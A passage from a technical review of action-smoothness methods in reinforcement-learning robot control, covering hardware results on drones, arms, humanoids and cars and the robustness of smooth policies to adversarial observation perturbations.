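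Some of the saving may come from the controller reacting less. The agents with only the spatial penalty drew about as little current as those with full CAPS but tracked far worse. The smoothness score is an imperfect guide to energy use, because the agents with only the temporal penalty scored nearly three times as high as the PID controller but drew slightly less current.

Every controller was rougher in flight than in simulation. The roughness score rose about 20-fold with the temporal penalty alone, 18-fold with the spatial penalty alone and eightfold with both. The absolute rise was by far the largest for the temporal penalty, which does little to account for the sensor noise and unmodeled motion of real flight. The temporal penalty did, however, give the best tracking of the three.

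Mysore's group did not fly a PPO controller trained with the simple reward and no penalty, because they did not expect it to be safe. The 79 percent difference is therefore between two complete training recipes, and the change of reward may account for part of it. Using Neuroflight's best agent gave the older method an advantage, which would tend to shrink the difference. All ten CAPS agents could fly, and this repeatability is at least as important in practice as the lower current.

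### A robot arm that had to hold still

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. In the Reach task, the arm's tip had to stay within a given distance of a target for one second. In Place Cube, the arm started out holding a cube and had to set it down within 5 cm of a target. The policies received camera images, the target's coordinates and the arm's joint readings.

The researchers trained five policies per method for Reach and three for Place Cube, all with PPO in simulation only. From each group they picked the policy with the highest simulated success rate at 5 cm and ran it on the real arm. They used neither reward penalties nor domain randomization (varying the simulator's properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of machines).

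| Method | Reach within 10 cm, simulation | Reach within 10 cm, real arm | Reach within 5 cm, real arm | Place Cube, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 3 of 36 (8%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 100% | 18 of 36 (50%) | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 100% | 26 of 36 (72%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 5 of 10 |

Plain PPO swung the arm back and forth more on the real machine than in simulation, and the tip rarely stayed near the target. Its smoothness score rose from 4.3 in simulation to 6.1 on the real machine, while the scores of CAPS and CATS stayed near 0.1. The benefit of smoothing at 10 cm is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between CATS and CAPS is less certain, because two equally good policies would differ by that much in roughly 5 to 10 percent of such comparisons. The trials on the arm used only one policy per method, so they don't show how much another training run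 would have changed the result.

The Place Cube results don't show which method succeeds more often, because five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. The commands did differ greatly in smoothness, with a score of 0.98 for PPO and 0.09 for both smoothed policies. Ahn and colleagues suggest that jitter did less harm here because the arm only had to approach the target and let go, without holding its position.

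Even the smooth policies performed much worse on the real arm. At 5 cm, CAPS fell from 99.9 percent in simulation to zero, although its commands were slightly smoother there than in the simulator. An arm can evidently move smoothly and still stop in the wrong place. A plausible cause is that real camera images differ from simulated ones, and smoothing the motor commands does not correct a misjudged position.

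### Walking robots with Lipschitz-limited policies

Chen, He and colleagues tested the gradient penalty for humanoids on four robots: two Fourier GR1 models, the Unitree H1 and the much smaller Berkeley Humanoid. They first compared it with the usual smoothing methods in simulation. The table gives averages over three training runs. Action jitter is the third derivative of the commands with respect to time, and energy is mechanical power at the joints.

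| Training | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter on the actions | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

The gradient penalty cut simulated energy use by 42 percent and the task return by 10 percent. Smoothness rewards gave similar reductions of 39 and 8 percent. The main advantage of the gradient penalty is that it replaces several reward terms with a single weight, but that weight still needs tuning. At five times the chosen value, the return fell to 16.1 and the joints moved only about a quarter as fast.

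On the real robots, the researchers ran three trained policies per robot type for ten seconds each on smooth, soft and rough ground. Action jitter hardly depended on the ground. On the H1, for example, it was 1.11 on smooth ground, 1.18 on soft and 1.20 on rough. The trials show that such policies can walk on quite different machines without further training, but they can't show that the penalty was responsible, because no unsmoothed policy or rival method ran on the hardware.

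Other teams have since adopted the approach. *DAMP* (2026) includes the same gradient penalty as part of a larger training method for humanoids. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* reports that its policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 had lower joint power, less action fluctuation and more accurate speed tracking than other policies. The robot also crossed sand, slippery pebbles and sponge pads, and the Lipschitz limit helped most where its feet tended to slip.

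### Tuned rewards and explicit limits

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, September 2026) bears directly on whether well-tuned reward penalties would have been enough. The team trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with several methods. Their own method, DeCap, sets explicit limits on how fast the commands change and on each joint's speed, acceleration and torque. The limits are tight for the arms and loose for the legs, which have to absorb shocks. During training, once any of these quantities passes 70 percent of its limit, the episode may end at random, and the chance increases as the quantity grows. A policy that moves too violently loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

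| Method, in simulation | Rate of change of commands, upper body | Rate of change of commands, lower body | Energy, lower body | Return for speed tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty on first differences | 4.57 | 11.99 | 16.77 | 39.0 |
| Reward penalty on first and second differences | 1.72 | 5.92 | 6.87 | 36.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.75 | 10.41 | 30.7 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 6.90 | 35.0 |

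The stronger reward penalty matched the gradient penalty on the upper body, beat it on the lower body, and kept more of the return. This comparison is more neutral than most because Panchal's group had no stake in either method, though they may have tuned both less carefully than DeCap. This result and the near tie in the study by Chen, He and colleagues suggest that tuned reward penalties can do as well as a Lipschitz penalty on humanoids. If so, the main argument for the Lipschitz penalty is that it is easier to tune.

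The researchers then ran DeCap and the stronger reward penalty on the real G1, three times each along identical walking paths. The upper-body commands changed at 0.10 radians per second with DeCap and 0.25 with the penalty. The leg commands changed at almost the same rate with both methods (1.04 and 1.03), yet leg energy was 3.06 with DeCap and 4.19 with the penalty. Smoother commands can't easily explain that saving. DeCap's torque limit might, but the two methods used the same leg energy in simulation, so the cause remains unclear.

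Motion sensors on the robot's head, torso and wrist recorded less shaking with DeCap on all five surfaces tested. The difference was clearest on carpet and grass. On gravel, the torso's average rotation speed fell from 0.58 to 0.49 radians per second, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.26, a difference that cannot be distinguished from chance with only three runs. When the robot carried a 1.2 kg load in one hand, an operator had to steady it under the reward-trained policy but not under DeCap.

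*LoComposition* also supports using explicit limits. When the Go2's operational limits were reward penalties instead of hard constraints, the policy exceeded the torque limit by up to 37.8 newton-meters, and did so about 15 times as often.

### Small cars and the role of domain randomization

Song and colleagues tested LipsNet++ on a small wheeled robot that had to follow a path and avoid an obstacle while they added noise to its sensor readings. As the noise increased, an ordinary network steered more erratically and crashed in one run, while LipsNet++ finished the course. The trial shows that LipsNet++ can cope with random sensor noise on a physical vehicle. Because the researchers generated the noise, it is weaker evidence of how the network handles unplanned differences between a simulator and a real machine.

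Those differences were the main factor in a test with miniature racing cars. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, adapted CAPS to a 1:18 scale car that steers by camera. Random noise on single pixels does not produce a realistic similar state, so they instead rotated, shifted and rescaled the image or changed its brightness, contrast and sharpness. They also weakened the penalty whenever the car's speed or reward was low, so that it could still turn sharply in a bend.

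In simulation, the success rate over 100 runs rose from 59 percent with plain SAC to 95 percent with the full method, and the average lap time fell from 18.1 to 13.1 seconds. The steering's smoothness score improved only from 0.070 to 0.058. The success rate was 84 percent with the spatial penalty alone and 65 percent with the temporal penalty alone. Nearly all the benefit of the spatial penalty came from rotating, shifting and rescaling the views of the track. The policy may therefore have gained more from learning to handle slightly displaced views than from steering more smoothly.

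On a real 36-meter track, each controller made 15 attempts. Plain SAC finished 7 and the full method finished 11, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the lap time improved by only 3 percent. All these controllers had trained with random image textures, a form of domain randomization. Without it, the car finished no runs, so this car needed randomization, while smoothing was at best a useful addition. A car using the method later won the 2022 AWS DeepRacer championship with a record lap of 13.756 seconds, but the track there had better grip, and a race between different teams' cars does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

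The other studies suggest that randomization does not replace smoothing either. Chen, He and colleagues randomized the simulator in training, and their unsmoothed policies were still the roughest by far. Bronars's group could not remove a real arm's oscillation by varying the simulator's parameters. Randomization does not train a policy to act smoothly if jitter does not reduce its reward on the simulated machines. The large gains on the Franka arm are harder to interpret because Ahn's group left randomization out. Those gains show that smoothing helps a policy that has no other preparation for transfer to a real machine, but a well-randomized PPO policy might have closed some of the gap.

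### Measured power and inferred wear

Only the drone study measured electric current. The energy figures for the G1 are based on the torques and speeds of its joints, so they measure mechanical power and miss some of the energy its motors use. A leg that holds a weight without moving has zero mechanical power, but its motor still draws current and heats up. The energy savings reported for the gradient penalty were measured only in simulation.

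None of these studies measured wear. Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS reduced the heating and wear of the drone's motors. Their measurements of electrical current support the claim about heating, since current heats the motors. Reduced wear is a reasonable inference, but testing it would require running motors until they fail, or at least inspecting gears and bearings after many hours of use.

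A study by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to measuring wear, though only in simulation. They trained a heating, ventilation and air conditioning controller to set target temperatures and air damper positions in a two-zone building, simulated with equations they had fitted to recorded data. With a jerk penalty in the reward, the equipment switched on and off 60 percent less often.

Switching is a more direct measure of wear than a smoothness score, because equipment that switches on and off lasts for only a limited number of starts. Switching also affects energy use, since starting takes more power than steady running. But Ahmed's group did not measure an energy saving. They cite reductions of about 10 percent from other control methods that limit peak demand, and those results do not apply to a jerk penalty. Fewer starts could raise consumption if the system ran longer each time.

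## When a smooth policy limits the harm of false observations

An adversary chooses false observations to cause harm, unlike heat, gear wear and simulator errors, which harm a machine by accident. The argument for smoothness as a defense is that a policy with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes its action by at most $L\varepsilon$ when an observation is off by $\varepsilon$, and that small changes in action should reduce return only slightly.

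*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* points out that the action-change attack, which picks the perturbation that most changes the action at each step, amounts to calculating the policy's local Lipschitz constant. A certified limit on that constant therefore directly limits how much the attack can change the action. Limiting the effect on the return is harder, because the return depends on how the machine responds to a long series of altered actions.

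### A bound on the lost return

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* supplies the second step for policies that draw their actions from a probability distribution. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted return from state $s$ with true observations, and $\tilde V(s)$ the same quantity under the most harmful attack within the budget $\varepsilon$. Then

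$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\;\max_s\max_{\|\hat s-s\|\le\varepsilon} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

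A simple count shows where such a bound comes from. Imagine running the attacked controller next to an unattacked copy, both starting in the same state. If the total variation distance never exceeds $D$, the two can draw their random actions so that they differ at each step with probability at most $D$. Until they first differ, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. The chance that they have separated by the $t$-th action is at most $tD$, and after that each step can cost up to $2R_{\max}$. The discounted costs add up to

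$$2R_{\max}D\,(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2R_{\max}D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 1 percent more than the published formula gives, a difference too small to affect what follows. The first term in the formula's brackets appears to lack a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, state the bound with the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

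$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \le \sqrt2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\;\max_s\max_{\hat s}\sqrt{D_{KL}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the constant in the bound is about 14,000 times the largest reward. For two Gaussian policies with the same spread $\sigma_a$ and mean actions a distance $d$ apart, $D_{KL}=d^2/2\sigma_a^2$, so the bound becomes $9{,}901\,R_{\max}\,d/\sigma_a$. But discounted returns always lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is tighter than this limit only if the attack moves the mean action by less than about $0.02\,\sigma_a$.

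Few policies come close to meeting this condition. With $L=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean action can move by 0.4. If $\sigma_a=0.3$, the bound on the loss is about $13{,}000R_{\max}$, which is 66 times the largest possible loss. The bound would be informative only if $\varepsilon$ were below 0.0015. A shorter horizon relaxes the condition. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound stays informative as long as the mean action moves by less than about $0.22\,\sigma_a$.

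The bound is this loose because it assumes nothing about the machine, so it has to cover one on which the first different action, however small the difference, ruins the rest of the episode. On most machines, a slightly different torque leads to a slightly different state, and later actions can correct the difference. The bound gives a reason to penalize changes in the action distribution, but it guarantees almost nothing at the usual discount factors.

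### Controllers without randomness

A trained controller usually runs without exploration noise, and then the formula gives no information. Each action is a distribution with all its probability on one point, so the distributions for two different actions do not overlap. Their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, even if the actions differ by only a millionth.

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action. They approximate the total variation distance as $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,d/\sigma$, which is twice its usual value of about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. Even with the usual value, the bound is informative only up to $d\approx0.025\,\sigma$. The guarantee also covers only the noisy controller, and adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but worsens control.

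A more useful bound for a deterministic controller needs two facts about the machine. Suppose that changing the action by $d$ moves the next state by at most $Bd$. Suppose also that without an attack the closed loop always brings two states closer together, multiplying their distance by at most $\rho<1$ at each step. An attack then adds at most $BL\varepsilon$ of deviation per step, while the loop shrinks the deviation that was already there. The distance from the unattacked path never exceeds

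$$BL\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots)=\frac{BL\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

Smoothing lowers $L$. But the policy is part of the loop, so smoothing also changes $\rho$ and can push it toward 1.

### When a gentler controller is easier to mislead

A machine with a single state variable shows both effects. Let

$$x' = 1.2\,x+u, \qquad u=-k\,(x+\delta),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\delta$ is the error in the observation. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 percent per step, much as an upright pendulum tips over. The policy's Lipschitz constant is $k$. Substituting the action gives $x'=(1.2-k)x-k\delta$, so $B=1$ and $\rho=|1.2-k|$.

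An adversary who can falsify every reading by up to $\varepsilon$ can force a lasting deviation of

$$\frac{k\varepsilon}{1-|1.2-k|}.$$

If the readings instead have independent random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the state settles into fluctuations with standard deviation

$$\frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(1.2-k)^2}}.$$

| Steepness $k$ | Worst lasting deviation under attack | Standard deviation under noise |
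|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 3.0 ε | 0.69 σ |
| 0.37 | 2.2 ε | 0.66 σ |
| 0.5 | 1.7 ε | 0.70 σ |
| 0.8 | 1.3 ε | 0.87 σ |
| 1.2 | 1.2 ε | 1.2 σ |
| 1.5 | 2.1 ε | 1.6 σ |

Smoothing the controller by lowering $k$ from 1.5 to 1.2 reduces the effect of both random noise and the worst attack. As $k$ falls below 1.2, the worst attack does more damage, while noise has less effect until $k$ reaches about 0.37. A designer who tunes this controller on random sensor noise would pick $k\approx0.37$, and a persistent attack could then push the state almost twice as far as with $k=1.2$. Below $k=0.2$, the controller is too weak to stabilize the machine even with perfect sensors. Pendulum policies under attack also do best at a middle level of smoothness.

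For $k$ below 1.2, the most harmful attack is a constant offset. The gentle controller needs a large apparent error before it pushes hard enough to stop the drift, so the state moves far from zero first. Because this takes time, smoothness does protect this machine against a brief attack. After one false reading, the state is off by $0.37\,\varepsilon$ with the gentle controller and $1.2\,\varepsilon$ with the steep one, and the gentle controller does worse only from the fifth step on.

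The result also depends on whether the machine is stable without control. If we replace the factor 1.2 with a general $a$, a constant offset $\varepsilon$ causes a deviation of $k\varepsilon/(1-a+k)$ for stable controllers with $k\le a$. When $a$ is below 1, the machine settles by itself, and a lower $k$ always reduces the deviation. For example, with $a=0.8$, the deviation is $0.8\,\varepsilon$ at $k=0.8$ and $0.6\,\varepsilon$ at $k=0.3$. When $a=1$, as in the one-number tracking problem, the deviation is $\varepsilon$ for every $k$. When $a$ is above 1, a gentler controller (one with a lower $k$) increases the deviation.

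Motor limits can turn a larger deviation into a complete failure. Suppose the action in the $a=1.2$ example cannot exceed 1 in size. The motor can then hold the machine only while $x$ is between −5 and 5, because beyond that the drift is stronger than the motor. A constant offset of 2 moves the state to −2.4 when $k=1.2$, where it stays. With $k=0.3$ the state would have to settle at −6, so the machine passes −5 and the motor can no longer bring it back.

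Young and Pugeault (2024) measured whether trained closed loops bring nearby states together in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. The gap between two almost identical states grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, so it closes when the exponent is negative. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which plans with a learned model of its environment, on seven simulated tasks. The exponent was negative for SAC and TD3 on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, and positive for all three algorithms on the walker and cheetah tasks.

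In one test, Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle of an SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees. The original and altered runs separated clearly after about 50 steps and ended with very different returns. This test changed the true state, but a single false observation has a similar effect one step later because it alters the action. A positive Lyapunov exponent rules out a contraction factor $\rho$ below 1, so the bound $BL\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ does not apply to these walkers. A false reading need not make them fall, though, since two walkers can be out of step and both walk well.

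The same measurements include a controller that takes no action, which is as smooth as a policy can be. Its exponent was zero on every task, meaning it neither amplified disturbances nor corrected them. Young and Pugeault did not report how steep the trained policies were, so their results don't show whether smoothing would have lowered the exponents.

Young and Pugeault's remedy targets the loop instead of the policy's slope. While training Dreamer V3, they penalized the spread among several predicted futures that started from the same state. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks. For a standing walker, it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, so the gap between trajectories doubled about every 11 steps instead of every 4. The exponent became negative only on the point-mass task. Under random observation noise, the penalty improved the return on four of six tasks and left it about the same on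 the other two. They did not test the policies against an adversary.

### Attacks that cause no jitter

The smoothness score can miss the most harmful attack. In the linear example with $k=0.3$, a constant offset of $\varepsilon$ moves the state to $-3\varepsilon$. The command then stays at $0.6\,\varepsilon$, which adds nothing to the score because it is constant.

An attack that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ makes the command swing between $+0.35\,\varepsilon$ and $-0.35\,\varepsilon$ at every step. This is the highest frequency possible, so the score rises. But the state moves only $0.16\,\varepsilon$ away from zero, because each push cancels most of the one before. An operator who watches for jitter would notice this attack and miss the constant offset, which does 19 times as much harm. The adversary can also introduce the offset gradually, so that even its start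 barely shows in the spectrum.

A low smoothness score during an attack is therefore not evidence that the attack has failed, and a temporal penalty has the same limitation.

### Directions the trajectory never takes

A second weakness is specific to methods that smooth only over time. Ahn and colleagues point out that these methods limit the policy's slope only along the machine's own path, but an attacker's false observations don't have to lie on that path.

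Suppose two sensors measure the same joint angle, with readings $p$ and $q$, and the policy is

$$\pi(p,q) = -0.5\,p + c\,(p-q).$$

When the readings are true, $p=q$ and the second term is zero for any $c$. The return, the smoothness score and the temporal penalty are therefore the same for $c=0$ and $c=100$, so training in a noiseless simulator does not favor the smaller value. But an attacker who changes only $q$ by $\varepsilon$ moves the action by $c\,\varepsilon$.

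The CATS proof does not rule this out. It limits the average difference between actions in states that share a next state, and $p=q$ in all of those states. The falsified observation gives two different angles for one joint, so it does not match any state the machine can be in.

Real observations contain many readings that depend on each other, such as a joint's speed and the change in its angle, though few are exact copies. Noise in the training observations also makes $p$ and $q$ differ, so training penalizes a large $c$. A spatial penalty with random shifts has this effect by design, as does the version of CATS that adds noise to the next state.

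The noise tests by Ahn's group are somewhat reassuring because CATS policies reacted weakly to random errors, which affect every direction. In Hopper, which has 11 readings, random errors of up to a quarter of each reading's usual spread typically moved the action by 0.07. If the policy responds linearly over that range, an attacker who uses the full range on all 11 readings can move the action at most $\sqrt{3\times11}\approx5.7$ times as far, or about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. This figure is an average over visited states, and the policy may react much more strongly in some of them.

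### Smooth policies that are nearly optimal

If the linear machine needs $k=1.2$, smoothing it further reduces its protection. A defender of smoothness can reply that most physical tasks also have good smooth policies, so they don't force such a choice. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind. The paper is about groups of cooperating controllers, but the theorem also covers a single controller.

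They assume a finite list of $|A|$ actions and rewards of size at most 1. For the same action in two different states, the rewards may differ by at most $L_r$ times the distance between the states, and the distributions of the next state by at most $L_P$ times that distance. They measure differences between distributions in the $L_1$ norm, which is twice the total variation distance. Then for every $\xi>0$ there is a policy that loses at most $2\xi/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal return in any state, and whose action probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of at most

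$$\frac{|A|\log|A|\;L_Q}{\xi}, \qquad L_Q = L_r+\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof builds the policy explicitly:

1. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It changes with $s$ at a rate of at most $L_Q$, because nearby states give similar rewards and similar next states.
2. The optimal policy takes the action with the highest $Q^*$, so it jumps wherever two actions swap places. Replace it with a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau=\xi/\log|A|$.
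3. These probabilities change gradually because $Q^*$ does, which gives the Lipschitz constant.
4. On average, this random choice falls short of the best action by at most $\tau\log|A|=\xi$ at each step. The discounted total is at most $\xi/(1-\gamma)$.

The estimate that Bukharin and colleagues use in the last step does not follow from their choice of $\tau$. The standard estimate given here fixes the proof and halves the loss.

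A policy can be smooth in this theorem's sense and still be very steep. With two actions, $L_r=L_P=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, we get $L_Q=100$. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, when the return is at most 100, the theorem requires $\xi=0.05$ and allows a Lipschitz constant of about 2,800. Bukharin and colleagues prove that an attack on a policy with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ reduces its return by at most $2L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For this policy, that bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below four millionths. The two theorems together therefore don't guarantee a policy that is both nearly optimal and usefully robust, although particular tasks can have one. On the pendulum, a policy with a certified constant of 4 lost almost no return.

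The assumption about next states also excludes most deterministic systems. In these systems, two nearby states usually lead to two different next states. The next-state distributions then do not overlap, so their $L_1$ distance is 2 however close the states are, and no finite $L_P$ exists. Bukharin and colleagues name the MuJoCo robot simulator and the pendulum task as examples of smooth environments, but both follow deterministic equations of motion, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. Random disturbances to the motion would make the next-state distributions overlap.

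Finally, the theorem's policy has smooth action probabilities, but the commands it samples may not be smooth. Where full torque to the left and full torque to the right are equally good, it chooses between them at random with equal probability at every step, so the motor signal jumps between the extremes. Sending the average torque instead would remove the jitter, but that average can be a bad action even when both torques are good.

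### Tasks in which the best policy switches

A vehicle driving toward an obstacle can pass it on the left or on the right, but averaging the two steers it into the obstacle. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, trained a controller for this task with DQN, an algorithm that chooses from a short list of actions. The controller learned to steer left from the left half of the road and right from the right half. They added measurement noise of magnitude 0.1 to the vehicle's sideways position. The vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the center line, but crashed when it started on the line, because the noise kept changing which half of the road it appeared to be in.

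In the second task, which has continuous actions, a point moves around a circle at a speed between −1 and 1 and has to stop at a goal. PPO learned to take the shorter way round from either side. With noise of the same magnitude, a point that started directly opposite the goal was still near its starting position after four seconds.

Smoothing cannot remove this trap. For the goal to be stable, the policy must push the point back from both sides, so the action has opposite signs just to the left and just to the right of the goal. If the policy is continuous, the action must therefore also pass through zero somewhere on the rest of the circle, and the point stops there. A gentler policy makes the trap worse because the point leaves its neighborhood more slowly. If the action's slope at the trap is 1, a point that starts 0.01 radians away takes 4.6 seconds to get 1 radian away. With a slope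 of 20, it takes about one second.

An adversary can use the trap at any slope. Whenever the point is within $\varepsilon$ of the place where the action is zero, the adversary reports that it is exactly there. The policy then outputs zero, and the point stays where it is without jitter.

Bukharin and colleagues give two arguments for smooth policies in tasks that aren't smooth. First, many tasks are non-smooth in only a small part of the state space, such as the moment of touchdown in LunarLander, so preferring smooth policies does little harm elsewhere. Second, where the optimal policy switches sharply, it is usually fragile, so a smooth policy may get more reward under perturbation even if it gets less without it. The second argument applies to the obstacle course if the vehicle always passes on the left, which makes some routes longer but requires no switch. It doesn't help on the circle,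 where every continuous policy with a stable goal has a second resting point.

Switches also limit a more recent argument that robustness and performance are compatible. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies a model where the adversary may only use perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under this condition, a policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under the strongest attack. The condition excludes every false observation that crosses a switch. In continuous control it can exclude far more. In the linear example, the best action changes with every change in $x$, so the adversary could not falsify anything.

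Even when a policy that is both optimal and robust exists, training may not find it. Li and colleagues compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. Training against the adversary lowered the return on true observations by 32 percent on Hopper and 72 percent on HalfCheetah, with Walker and Ant in between. They attribute the loss to local optima that the adversary creates during training, rather than to a conflict between optimality and robustness.

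For their two tasks, de Priester and colleagues propose adding memory to the controller rather than making the policy smoother. They train one policy to go clockwise and another to go counterclockwise, on regions that overlap around the point opposite the goal. The controller stores which policy it is using and switches only when the observation leaves that policy's region. On the circle, the overlap is about 0.8 radians wide, so errors of 0.1 cannot make the controller switch back and forth. In their tests, it reached the goal from starting points where the PPO policy got stuck.

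They require the overlap to be wider than the largest error. Against an adversary, the overlap should be more than twice that error, since a false reading can be off by $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The circle easily meets this stricter condition. With a wide enough overlap, the argument depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they are random, so it also rules out repeated switching under attack, even though the controller's response to its observations still has a jump.

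## Tests under adversarial attack

A controller that survives an attack has proved little unless the attack was strong. Researchers use four main kinds of attack on observations, all limited to a budget $\varepsilon$. From the least to the most informed, they are:

- A random perturbation ignores the policy and draws every error by chance.
- The action-change attack searches at each step for the false observation that changes the action most.
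- An attack through the critic searches for the false observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated future reward.
- A learned adversary uses reinforcement learning to minimize the return over the whole episode.

The action-change attack can be ineffective because a large change in the action isn't always harmful. In the linear example of an unstable machine with $k=0.3$, errors of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ change the action equally, so the attack's objective doesn't distinguish between them. A learned adversary could learn to apply a constant offset, which is far more harmful than errors of random sign.

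### From random errors to a learned adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed how to train such an adversary. They keep the policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment:

1. The adversary, a neural network, receives the true state and outputs an error.
2. The algorithm clips the error to the budget and adds it to the observation.
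3. The policy acts on the false observation, and the environment returns a reward $r$.
4. The adversary receives $-r$, and PPO updates its weights.

For a fixed policy without memory, finding the best adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which has an optimal solution under mild conditions. Training the adversary does not require access to the policy's gradients. However, training only approximates the best adversary, so the policy's return against the trained adversary is an upper bound on its true worst-case return.

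Li and colleagues ran all these attacks on the simulated Hopper, changing each reading by at most 0.075. The table shows the mean return of an ordinary PPO policy and of one trained against the strongest adversary.

| Attack | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3081 | 2101 |
| Random perturbation | 2923 | 2058 |
| Through the critic | 2035 | 3156 |
| Action change | 1763 | 2225 |
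| Through a critic trained for the attack | 756 | 1001 |
| Learned adversary | 79 | 1032 |

Random errors reduced the ordinary policy's return by 5 percent, the action-change attack by 43 percent and the learned adversary by 97 percent. Testing only with random noise would have made this policy look robust. The adversarially trained policy keeps about half its clean return in the worst case.

The attack through the critic was weaker here than the action-change attack, so an attack that uses more information does not always do more damage. The critic attack depends on an accurate critic, and it became much stronger when the researchers trained a separate critic for it. Without that separate critic, the attack raised the adversarially trained policy's return by half.

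The action-change attack can also miss almost all of a policy's vulnerability. On Walker, it lowered the ordinary policy's return by only 3 percent, from 4662 to 4507. PA-AD, a learned adversary with the same budget, lowered the return to 336. It learns which way to push the action, then uses the policy's gradient to find an observation that pushes it that way.

### A penalty tested on its own measure

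In 2020, Shen and colleagues tested SR²L, their penalty on the largest action change within a radius, on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. They added either random errors or errors from a ten-step action-change attack, and ran ten episodes per policy at each strength. The return of the penalized policies declined more slowly than that of the unpenalized ones and varied less under large errors.

The attack maximizes the same quantity that the training penalty reduces, with the same number of gradient steps, so it is not surprising that the attack moved the actions less. The return also held up, which is more informative because the penalty does not include the return. Changes to the actions can also greatly reduce the return in HalfCheetah. In tests by Li's group, this attack cut an ordinary policy's return from 5048 to 918. But Shen's group did not use an attack designed to lower the return, so their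 test does not show what a learned adversary would have done.

### Certified limits on the pendulum and in Pong

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* reports a stronger test, on a pendulum that has to swing up and balance. The simulator is differentiable, so the researchers could compute how each false observation affects the reward and use gradient descent to adjust a whole sequence of errors to lower it. They did this in four successive windows of 50 time steps (2.5 seconds) each. Unlike the action-change attack, this attack accounts for later effects, though gradient descent may still miss the worst sequence.

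Without an attack, the policy with a certified Lipschitz constant of 4 performs almost as well as the ordinary one, which also makes the comparison fair in a way that most are not. Under an attack of Euclidean size 0.11, the ordinary policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the Lipschitz-limited policy kept it upright with small oscillations. This attack can change the limited policy's torque by at most 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it can reverse the ordinary policy's torque near a point where that policy switches direction.

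When observations were delayed by 0.1 seconds, the ordinary policy again failed and the limited one succeeded. The researchers trained ten policies for each limit and tested them from 1,024 starting positions. Robustness improved steadily as the limit fell, until the limit reached 3, which was too strict.

The second test used the Atari game Pong, in which the policy sees images and chooses among a few paddle movements. The simulator has no usable gradient, so Barbara's group used action-change attacks instead. The table gives the smallest perturbation that made each policy lose. The Euclidean size measures the change across the whole image, and the per-pixel size is the most that any pixel may change. A perfect score is 21.

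| Network | Certified limit | Steepest slope found | Clean score | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
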